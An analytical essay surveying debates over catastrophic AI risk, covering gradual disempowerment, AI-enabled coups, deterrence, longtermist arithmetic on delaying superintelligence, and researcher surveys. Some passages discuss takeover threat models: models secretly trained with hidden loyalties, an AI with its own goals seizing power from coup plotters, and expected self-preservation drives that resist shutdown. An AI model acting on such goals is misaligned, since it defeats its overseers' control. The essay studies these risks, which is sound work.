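Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, riots begin, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

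Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that trouble can spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent, and the same connections also spread vaccines. Her scenario makes a global crisis believable but gives less reason to think that nobody would ever rebuild.

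She also responds to the objection that such a complicated process is impossible to track, arguing that its complexity is a reason to develop better monitoring and to simulate how the disruptions interact. That is sensible, but almost any bad news about AI will seem to fit the theory until somebody specifies which measurements would indicate danger.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both Kasirzadeh's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, under gradual loss of control, which it treats as unintentional and as involving many AI systems. But Kasirzadeh describes a society that becomes fragile and breaks, while *Gradual Disempowerment* describes one that might run smoothly, with less crime and rapid growth, while its people lose control of it. An official watching for blackouts and market crashes could miss this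 second danger.

### Seizing power with obedient machines

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. AI could do their work instead. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could secretly train a model to serve the developer's interests and then sell it to an army. Or a few people at a leading company could have sole use of a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

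Each of these plans works better if alignment succeeds, and some safety precautions would also help the plotters. For example, the tight security and restricted access that Google DeepMind's researchers want would leave fewer people in control of the best systems. Merging rival projects into one would relieve the pressure to neglect safety, but whoever ran the merged project would have no competitor to check them. A halt would require someone to inspect the data centres and punish violations, and a government with that authority might quietly exempt itself.

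The two dangers can overlap, though. Someone who staged a coup with AI would have to put it in charge of weapons and administration, and could not easily use human officials to monitor it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then take power from them. Some safeguards also work against both dangers. Checking an AI for hidden loyalty to a company's chief executive is much the same job as checking it for a hidden goal that nobody chose. Davidson and his co-authors favour such audits, shared access to the most dangerous capabilities, and rules against AI helping with coups.

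### Central control, dispersal and deterrence

People who agree that rivalry and unequal power are the main problem can still recommend very different responses if one American company gets a year ahead of everyone else.

One proposal is to put the company's work under a government or an international body, so that its researchers could take their time over safety without worrying about competitors. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, with international monitoring, strict rules for development and a coordinated emergency response, comparable to the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks she prefers a network of separate bodies, each watching one part of society and sharing what it learns, and she thinks governments should combine the two systems. The combination would give some authority the power to stop a dangerous project, but it does not settle who would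 stop that authority.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distrusts such concentrations of power. In a 2023 essay he proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without a central authority deciding who deserves protection. These include vaccines, air filtration and secure software. If everyone is hard to attack, a company with a year's lead in AI has less opportunity to dominate them.

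Dispersal makes misalignment harder to prevent, because more developers can make a fatal mistake. If each of ten developers independently had a 2% chance of losing control of a powerful system, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18%. Whether that is worse than a single project with a 2% chance depends on what happens after a failure. A rogue system might face well-defended opponents with their own AI if there were many advanced projects, but no serious resistance if it had escaped from the only one. Buterin did not want to rely on defence alone, and in 2025 he suggested that the world should be able to cut its computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency, which would require considerable central coordination.

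Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would instead rely on rival states to restrain one another. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that aggressively sought dominance through AI could expect others to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or possibly strikes on its data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation because such sabotage is relatively easy. They also want states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

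The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A missile launch happens at a definite moment, but a company might move gradually from ordinary progress to a bid for dominance. A rival could therefore attack too soon and start a war over a small improvement in AI, or wait until it was too late. States that feared sabotage would also have reason to hide and fortify their data centres, which would make sabotage harder.

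Even if deterrence worked, it would only prevent one state from dominating the others. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to compete by using AI, and Kulveit and colleagues list this competition among the pressures that would push governments to replace people. Washington and Beijing could maintain a stable balance while both governments needed their citizens less every year.

These disagreements mostly depend on whether people could hold a central authority to account more easily than they could contain many independent developers. Nobody has done either with superhuman AI. In these writings, diagnosis and remedy seem only weakly linked, or weakly "constrained" in Converse's terms, since you couldn't predict from someone's fear of concentrated power whether they wanted one AI project or many.

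### Whether AI that does what people want would correct the drift

The loss of human power that Kulveit and colleagues describe would take years, and if alignment worked, people would have excellent AI advisers throughout. A voter could ask her AI whether a proposed law would weaken her, who was lobbying for it and how to oppose it. Hardly anyone wants to become powerless, so AI systems that did what people wanted should help them avoid it. This is a serious problem for the theory, which is meant to explain how disaster could happen even if each system does as it is told.

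*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a version of this hope in an economic model where alignment deteriorates as AI does more work that people have not verified, but people can use AI to check more of the work. They can also practise in simulations to gain the experience they would once have gained in junior jobs. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since one of their proposals is AI delegates that represent people's interests and keep up with the competition.

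One reply, made in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), is that human control could shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before people had ceded authority. The paper also suggests that long-term studies and statistical forecasting might detect the change early, so the warning is mainly a reason to start measuring.

A better reply is that noticing a problem does not give anyone the power to stop it. For example, the managers of two haulage companies might both prefer to keep people in charge. Each asks an AI for advice and learns that everyone would be better off if both companies held back, but that a company that held back alone would go bankrupt. Both managers automate, even though their AI systems told the truth and did what their owners asked. Countries similarly continue to emit carbon despite knowing the dangers.

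The voter's AI adviser would also be arguing against a corporation's, which would have far more computing power and perhaps better information about which legislators to call. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to turn economic power into political influence and use that influence to gain more economic power.

However, AI could also make it easier to reach agreements and check that everyone is keeping them. The haulage companies might agree on a common limit, or persuade the government to impose one. Their chances would be best early on, while the state still needed its taxpayers and employers still needed their workers. But if the wage model is right, pay would be rising during this period, so people would have the least reason to complain.

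Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual accounts leave out the people who would fight back. He says that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow it down. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although in her account the resistance only leads to more surveillance. But he is right that neither paper gives much attention to strikes, political movements or governments that change course.

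Jedlička, who does not promise that such opposition would end well, compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, the expectation of superhuman AI might cause a social upheaval before the AI existed. In Kulveit and colleagues' view, an early upheaval could be more useful than a late one, because workers can stop a factory by striking only while the factory needs them.

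## The moral reasons given for concern

Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage at which people might be several times richer than today but have almost no say in how their society runs. Someone who cares mainly about comfort could call that a success, while someone who cares about self-government could call it a catastrophe, even if they agree on all the facts. People disagree much less about extinction, because most moral outlooks condemn it, though for different reasons. Those reasons start to matter once preventing extinction requires giving up other things people value.

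### People who have not been born

Longtermists start from the number of people who could live in the future. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left, and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use this to argue that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. More exactly, they claim that in today's most important decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the next century or so.

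"The Case for Strong Longtermism" cites estimates of 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity stays on Earth for a typical mammal's span, 10²⁷ if it settles the solar system, and 10⁴⁵ if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. Even a small chance of the larger futures accounts for most of the expected number of future lives. The paper estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save one life for about $4,000, so a billion dollars would save 250,000 people from malaria. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the same money would do as much good if it lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 400 million.

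Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, and many people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their treatment of very small probabilities is controversial and that their argument may depend on it. Other critics deny that it is a loss if happy people never come to exist. An Effective Altruism Forum *Paper summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's article explains that, on a person-affecting view, it matters that lives go well but not that there are more of them, so extinction is less bad.

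Bostrom applied the longtermist argument to the pace of technology in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that if the future is big enough, even a very long delay is worthwhile when it lowers existential risk. If civilisation could last a billion years and each year were equally valuable, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

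### People alive now

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this conclusion is too strong for a democracy. A government that acted on it would place almost any burden on people alive today for a tiny reduction in risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could have no contact with the outside world. It would cut pensions and medical care to pay for all this, and voters would soon remove it from office.

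Shulman and Thornley therefore make the case with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety. They estimate that a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion and would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. On average, that would save 181,500 American lives. The lowest value the Department of Transportation puts on preventing a death is $7 million, which makes the programme worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this at 7% a year, as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade, still leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans who are already alive.

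The weak point is the assumption that the programme would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like this one and claiming that the programme would avert a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That is a judgement, although they think 0.5 points is a better estimate. AI is also a small part of the programme, at up to $10 billion, so a reader could accept the whole calculation because of pandemics without being persuaded about AI. But at the same rates, $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000, so even a taxpayer who thinks an AI disaster very unlikely might find it worth the money.

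This argument supports spending money much more than slowing AI down, because a delay could lead to the deaths of people whom AI would have cured.

### What a year's delay has to buy

Suppose 8.2 billion people are alive and a year's delay in building superintelligence cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. On average the delay saves 8.2 million of them.

However, Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that doing without superintelligence is dangerous too, since about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million deaths a year. If AI medicine would have prevented a tenth of them, a one-year delay would lead to 6.2 million deaths. This is 0.076% of the world's 8.2 billion people, so the delay would save as many people as it loses if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points. With a cut of 0.1 points, it would save two million more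 people than it loses, and with a cut of 0.05 points, two million fewer.

The figure of one tenth is an assumption. Bostrom points out that new treatments need trials and then time to reach the whole world, so the true share might be lower at first. If AI would have prevented every death, the break-even point would rise to 0.76.

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, puts the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more, over 10,000 times the number alive today. With 100 trillion more lives at stake, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.000006 percentage points, or about one chance in sixteen million.

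That argument for delaying superintelligence leaves out the other things that could end humanity in the meantime, so longtermists need not favor every delay. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, gives engineered pandemics about a 3% chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential in the next hundred years, or roughly 0.03 percentage points a year. If superintelligence would have removed that danger, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by at least 0.03 percentage points to avoid raising the total risk.

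| Whose lives count | Break-even cut, ignoring other risks | Break-even cut, if AI would also have ended the pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.08 points | 0.11 points |
| People alive now, if AI would prevent all deaths | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |
| People alive now and 100 trillion later | 0.000006 points | 0.03 points |

Once the pandemic risk is included, a longtermist and someone who counts only living people differ much less than the population figures suggest. The longtermist's threshold then depends almost entirely on how dangerous the world would be without advanced AI. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two kinds of danger and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also thought selfish people who valued their own survival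 should accept more risk than that.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom sets future generations aside and asks what would give people alive today the longest and best lives. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching it therefore gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance of it going badly is below 97%.

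The 97% comes from adding up years instead of lives. A hundred people with 40 years each have 4,000 years between them. If they accept a 95% risk of death in exchange for a 5% chance of 1,400 years each, their expected total is 7,000. Most of them would surely refuse, and Bostrom himself remarks that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. He therefore adds versions in which distant years count for less or each extra year is worth less than the one before. Discounting makes a large difference to the simple choice between launching now and never, as his equations show:

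| How a person values the years | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| Every year counts the same | 97% |
| Years count for 3% less with each year of waiting | 44% |
| The same discount, but life after superintelligence is twice as good | 72% |

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people die in the meantime. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year and people don't discount the future, launching when the risk falls to about 19% gives the longest average life under his formula. That would take a little over nine years if the risk started at 50%, while a starting risk of 10% is already low enough to launch immediately.

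The formula overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It gives people an average of 40 more years to live by assuming that 2.5% of them die each year, or about 205 million people. The real number is 62 million, because most people alive are not yet old. With the actual death rate in the same formula, the risk at which to launch falls from 19% to about 6%. Bostrom's rate is more realistic for a delay of several decades, because people now alive would age over that time.

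In his more detailed models, it is generally best to reach the ability to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, because researchers would learn most once they could study the actual system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks a badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by pushing research into secret military projects, or by letting faster chips accumulate so that progress is explosive when the pause ends.

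The answer also depends on who is choosing. A sick or elderly person may not live to see a safer launch, and a poor person has less to lose. So Bostrom argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favor an earlier launch. He thinks the opposite view, that a person who reaches seventy has had a full life and the young should come first, appeals to people mostly because old age is currently so unpleasant.

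In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. His concern includes his own life, since he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, only that it might be part of a better view.

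The charge of accelerationism is therefore a little unfair, though a reader who remembers only the nautical slogan will probably take it as advice to hurry. Bostrom had also intended to analyse the timing from the point of view of all future generations, but left that for later work. He arrives at delays of a few years in most cases when he counts only living people, whereas in 2003 he could justify delays of millions of years by counting everyone who might ever live.

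### Futures with too much suffering

Some longtermists care more about preventing suffering than about ensuring that future generations exist. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor have argued that reducing the risk of astronomical suffering, or s-risk, is a neglected priority. Tobias Baumann divides s-risks into those where suffering is a by-product of something else, as in factory farming, those where someone inflicts it deliberately, and those where it occurs in nature without anyone intending it. An advanced AI might cause suffering as a by-product if it ran vast numbers of simulations that happened to be conscious, or deliberately if it carried out threats against people who refused its demands.

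For someone who counts only suffering, a lower risk of extinction has no value in itself. It may even be bad if humanity's long-term future would be mostly misery. In that case, no reduction in extinction risk could justify delaying AI if the delay left millions of people ill for another year.

Reducing the risk of a terrible future could justify delaying AI development. Suppose such a future would make a trillion beings suffer as much as a year's delay makes each of 6.2 million patients suffer. The delay would prevent as much expected suffering as it causes if it lowered the chance of that future by about 0.0006 percentage points, or one in 160,000. The calculation has the same form as before, but it now depends on the probability of a terrible future, which researchers who reduced the chance of extinction might not lower.

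Efforts to align AI might even increase the risk of suffering on a vast scale (s-risk). An AI that cared nothing for people would probably kill them, whereas one that developers had almost succeeded in aligning might keep them alive, out of a distorted concern for them, in conditions they would hate. Someone who worries mainly about s-risk could therefore fear a near miss more than a complete failure, and would want safety researchers to study near misses in particular.

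A person can accept all of this without welcoming extinction. An AI that killed everyone could go on to create new suffering, and hardly anybody cares only about suffering.

### Whether AI successors would count

Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. They point out that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for consciousness in a computer, and that digital minds could live in many more places and use energy more efficiently. Including digital minds raises the estimate for a future spent entirely on Earth from 10¹⁴ lives to 10¹⁸.

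If AI systems can suffer, people could mistreat them in enormous numbers. Alignment would not prevent this, because a system that did exactly what its owner wanted might still be miserable. Their possible suffering is therefore a reason to be careful about building AI systems, even if they pose no danger to people.

But if AI systems can also flourish, human extinction might not destroy everything longtermists value. Suppose a misaligned AI killed everyone and then filled the future with 100 trillion minds whose lives were as good as human lives would have been. On a strict count, the loss would be limited to the 8.2 billion people alive at the time. The break-even point for a year's delay would rise from 0.000006 points back to 0.08.

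Many people will think this shows that something is wrong with the strict count. They may care about humanity in particular, as a family cares about its own children and not just that children exist, and killing eight billion people would be monstrous whatever came afterwards. A practical objection is that nobody can reliably tell whether a machine that talks about its feelings has any, so people who handed the future to such machines might be leaving it to machines that feel nothing.

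Bostrom considers the moral status of digital minds important, but he leaves it out of his 2026 paper along with other "arcane" matters. Two people can agree on every forecast about what AI systems will do and still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe for the systems to replace humans, because one regards them as possible heirs and the other regards them as equipment.

### Dignity and human agency

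Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, gives grounds for rejecting the idea of AI as humanity's heir. Human beings, it says, "always transcend the sum of their achievements", their data and any possible technical simulation of them (quoted in USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). Leo's reason is that people are called to live in relationship with others and to give of themselves. If he is right, a machine that copied everything people do would not continue what is valuable about them, and people do not lose their worth when a machine can do their jobs.

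Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, on the rights of workers in the Industrial Revolution. According to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026), he warned that AI could widen inequality, weaken democracy and undermine what it means to be human. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports that he compared the AI race to the Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power and turns people into data points. These worries resemble those of the structural current, but they are based on the worth of each person rather than a theory of how institutions compete.

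In the encyclical, Leo XIV writes that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it reflects the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, had already warned that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of entire regions or even of humanity.

A person can value human agency without the theology. In *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), Brian Boyd praises the Amish for asking whether each new tool suits the way they want to live, and he wants other communities to do the same with AI. He criticises AI companies for claiming to act for all humanity, and he makes the same complaint about Yudkowsky's call to "shut it down". Ordinary readers have no power to do that, he argues, and thinking about it distracts them from choices they could make themselves.

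Boyd criticizes a project in which the Meaning Alignment Institute, with money from OpenAI, had a chatbot question 500 people about their values and then combined the answers into a single guide for an AI. He admires the work but doubts that one company's system could ever represent everyone fairly, because whoever chooses the options also shapes the answers. He would rather have several AI systems, each trained in the wisdom of one tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism.

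This approach is attractive for schools and telephones. It cannot deal with extinction, because a superintelligence could kill even the Amish farmers who refused to use it. Boyd partly concedes this by wanting governments to ban autonomous weapons entirely. His argument works better against a future in which AI does what people ask and they gradually stop deciding anything important, because communities used to refusing technologies would be better prepared to resist.

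Arguments from dignity also do not produce a break-even point. Someone who believes that people have a right to govern themselves would probably refuse to say how many cured patients that right is worth. But most religious and humanist traditions also value healing the sick, so they cannot dismiss the harm a delay would cause.

### When ethics changes the decision

A shared wish to prevent extinction is poor evidence of a shared moral outlook. A priest, a longtermist and a pensioner who wants to see her grandchildren grow up can all support an effort to prevent extinction without agreeing on why extinction is bad. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the presentation of Pope Leo's encyclical. Attending did not require him to be Catholic.

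Delay is harder to agree on, but how much the ethics matters depends on the size of the risk. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. If AI medicine would have prevented a tenth of deaths, a thirty-year halt would mean 186 million more deaths. Counting only people alive now, the halt would have to cut the risk by 2.3 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. Someone who puts the risk above 90%, and thinks a halt would remove much of it, can support one without longtermism. Someone who puts it at 1% could justify a thirty-year halt only by counting future generations or something else the calculation leaves out, because even removing the whole risk would cut it by less than 2.3 points. That person would also have to believe that other dangers would not do too much damage in the meantime.

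Supporters of a halt may also disagree about what should follow it. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares, despite their pessimism, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long wait. A humanist who campaigned with them might hope that nobody ever builds it.

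## Surveys and structured debates

A survey can show how many worried researchers want a halt and what else those who want one believe, which a collection of essays can't. But it has to reach the right people and cover more than the probability of disaster. Most surveys have sampled AI researchers in general, whether or not they worry.

The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. In late 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Roughly 40% of them gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%, according to Field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought the results leaned towards alarm. It also notes that Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist funders had supported AI Impacts.

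A survey's average depends heavily on who answers it, perhaps more than on who funds it. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* suggests that people who think the whole subject is stupid may not respond. The same post describes an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%.

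To learn what divides the worried from one another, a survey also has to ask about causes, values and remedies.

### Two clusters of statements

Field asked about several of these. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers in his own fellowship programme. He drew nine statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews, and respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

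He then calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of statements correlated. If people who agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs" also tend to agree that the risks are overstated, the correlation is positive, with a maximum of 1. If the two answers are unrelated, it is near 0. Field drew a line connecting two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25 and chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

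The lines formed two clusters. One linked the statements that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn a badly behaved AI off. The other linked the statements that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls these worldviews "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who leaned towards the "controllable tool" view also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

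A correlation of 0.25 is real but weak, since one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Some pairs in the network may have been more closely related.

The network also groups statements rather than people, so it could show two clusters even if researchers weren't divided into two camps. Suppose AI researchers were spread along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with most near the middle. The more worried ones would agree a little more with the second set of statements and a little less with the first, which would produce the same two clusters. Field's totals suggest something like this. In his sample, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Because those figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

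His averages by career show where safety researchers differed most from the others:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
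| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers were far less confident than the other respondents that an AI could be switched off, but only slightly more inclined to expect an AI to have drives that would make it resist. Their agreement with the statement on AI welfare was also about a point higher than everyone else's, although Field describes support for it as similar across the groups.

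The averages in that first column probably come from only seven people. Field reports that safety researchers were 9.3% of his sample, which would be about ten of 111 people. But his career percentages fit 86 answers better, which would make eight safety researchers, and their averages are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that seven of them rated the statements. If one of the seven had answered "agree" instead of "disagree" on a statement, its average would have changed by 0.29.

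The clusters therefore separate people who worry from people who don't, but they can't distinguish the MIRI view, prosaic alignment and the structural current from one another. None of the nine statements mentions misuse, concentrated power or the speed of takeoff. Daniel, the invented researcher who fears what governments will do with obedient AI, would agree both that AIs will be tools and that researchers should be concerned, so he would fit neither worldview.

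Real respondents raised his objection. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one said people think it comes from rogue AI, when slow structural harms such as inequality and the loss of a shared worldview are accumulating. Another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

### Whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the literature. He asked respondents how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the familiar argument that survival and resources serve almost any goal. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the remaining 16% presumably knew a little. So at least 37% had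 heard of it, and the figure is higher if any of the 63% had heard the name.

People familiar with AI safety concepts did tend to be more concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% among everyone else. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, and it doesn't show which came first, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about how it might go wrong.

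To get around this problem, Field ran an experiment. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, then asked them to rate the same nine statements again. The first text was Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem. The second was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies. The third was part of *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. The last, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article on AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

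Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field could not distinguish the change from chance. The arguments for concern and the text from *WIRED* had similar effects, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments isn't the only reason for scepticism. Participants liked Russell's text the most. Some complained that their text extrapolated naively from a graph. They disagreed with the argument itself, so explaining it again would not resolve their objection.

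Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The readings were also meant to take less than five minutes, and few people change their minds about catastrophic risk that quickly.

### Alignment researchers in 2024

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Their company, AE Studio, which also does alignment research, recruited nearly all of them through the forum LessWrong and gave $40 to charity for each eligible reply. Respondents who named an employer listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and about twenty others, but none listed MIRI.

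Most respondents were under 30 and 84% were men. About 55% called themselves at least somewhat politically progressive, and four were conservative. On a questionnaire about moral values, they scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, but their liberty scores were spread out in roughly a bell curve.

They thought tests of dangerous abilities and interpretability were the most promising kinds of research, and more theoretical approaches the least promising. That fits the shift towards experiment since MIRI's early years. But they generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment.

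Roughly two thirds of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. A reader objected that these are different policies, and Berg replied that the survey was only meant to find out whether researchers found the current pace acceptable. The question is fair for that purpose, but it is much less useful for telling the schools of thought apart, because someone who wants MIRI's halt and someone who wants six more months of testing before each release could have given the same answer.

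The three researchers also trained a program to predict each person's answer on pausing from their scores for personality and moral values. The liberty score was the most useful predictor. Berg concluded that how much researchers value liberty seems to shape their willingness to support a pause.

The published result does not show whether people who care most about liberty favor or oppose a pause. Opposition seems more likely, since governments would have to enforce a pause, but these people might also fear losing their liberty to AI companies. The program could choose only personality traits and values as predictors, so opinions about how hard alignment is might have predicted the answer much better. The same method found that people's own self-control best predicted whether they saw promise in research on controlling AI, which seems more like a coincidence of wording than a real finding.

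Respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer, and several of their guesses were wrong. They thought colleagues saw advancing AI's abilities and aligning it as incompatible and expected AGI within five years, but most held neither view. They also overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence. They were much better at guessing which research directions were popular.

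This matters for the question of ideology because a newcomer who asked members of the field what everyone else in it believes would think their views were more extreme and uniform than they are. A critic who relied on the field's reputation might make the same mistake.

AE Studio's companion survey of about 250 active effective altruists found that they also misjudged one another's views. About a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus and about 45% disagreed, but respondents had predicted much more support. A critic with data from larger surveys replied that highly engaged effective altruists do favour longtermist causes, while less engaged ones favour helping people sooner. Berg answered that almost everyone in his sample was highly engaged. Either way, being an effective altruist does not reliably indicate that someone is a longtermist.

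The respondents may be more junior than the typical researcher, since they read LessWrong and had time for a fifteen-minute survey. Berg replied that about 80% of them had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Most were therefore not hobbyists, but a forum where Yudkowsky's early readers gathered is still unlikely to provide a cross-section of researchers. The opinions on timing are also old for this field, dating from spring 2024.

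### What worried researchers expect to go wrong

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett came closer to asking about the diagnosis in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Their August 2020 survey went to 135 researchers at organisations including MIRI, FHI, Russell's centre at Berkeley and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five replied, a response rate of 56%, far above Field's 10%. Respondents estimated the likelihood of various routes to an existential catastrophe, including a superintelligence taking control, AI systems gradually gaining influence, war and deliberate misuse.

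No single route to catastrophe dominated. Even in 2020, researchers at the institutions that critics most often describe as one bloc disagreed considerably about which route was most likely.

The survey's designers warned that the scenarios overlap and that people should treat the results only as a rough guide. For example, respondents could have counted a war that began because an AI system had gained too much influence under either heading. One reader objected to a question that combined the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little. A designer defended the combination because different decisions about AI could have prevented either catastrophe, but admitted that the instructions should have explained this. The question still groups people who might want to hurry, for fear of using too little AI, with people who might want to stop, for fear of using too much.

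*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) describes another small survey, in which Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. The 44 who replied gave a median probability of 20% for existential risk from too little technical safety research, and 30% for existential risk from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended.

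Those figures were higher than other surveys of similar people had found. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* suspected that people with high estimates had been more likely to reply, or that something had pushed respondents' estimates up. Bensinger had suggested that some respondents might have followed an online discussion beforehand, or wanted to please a survey-writer they knew was worried.

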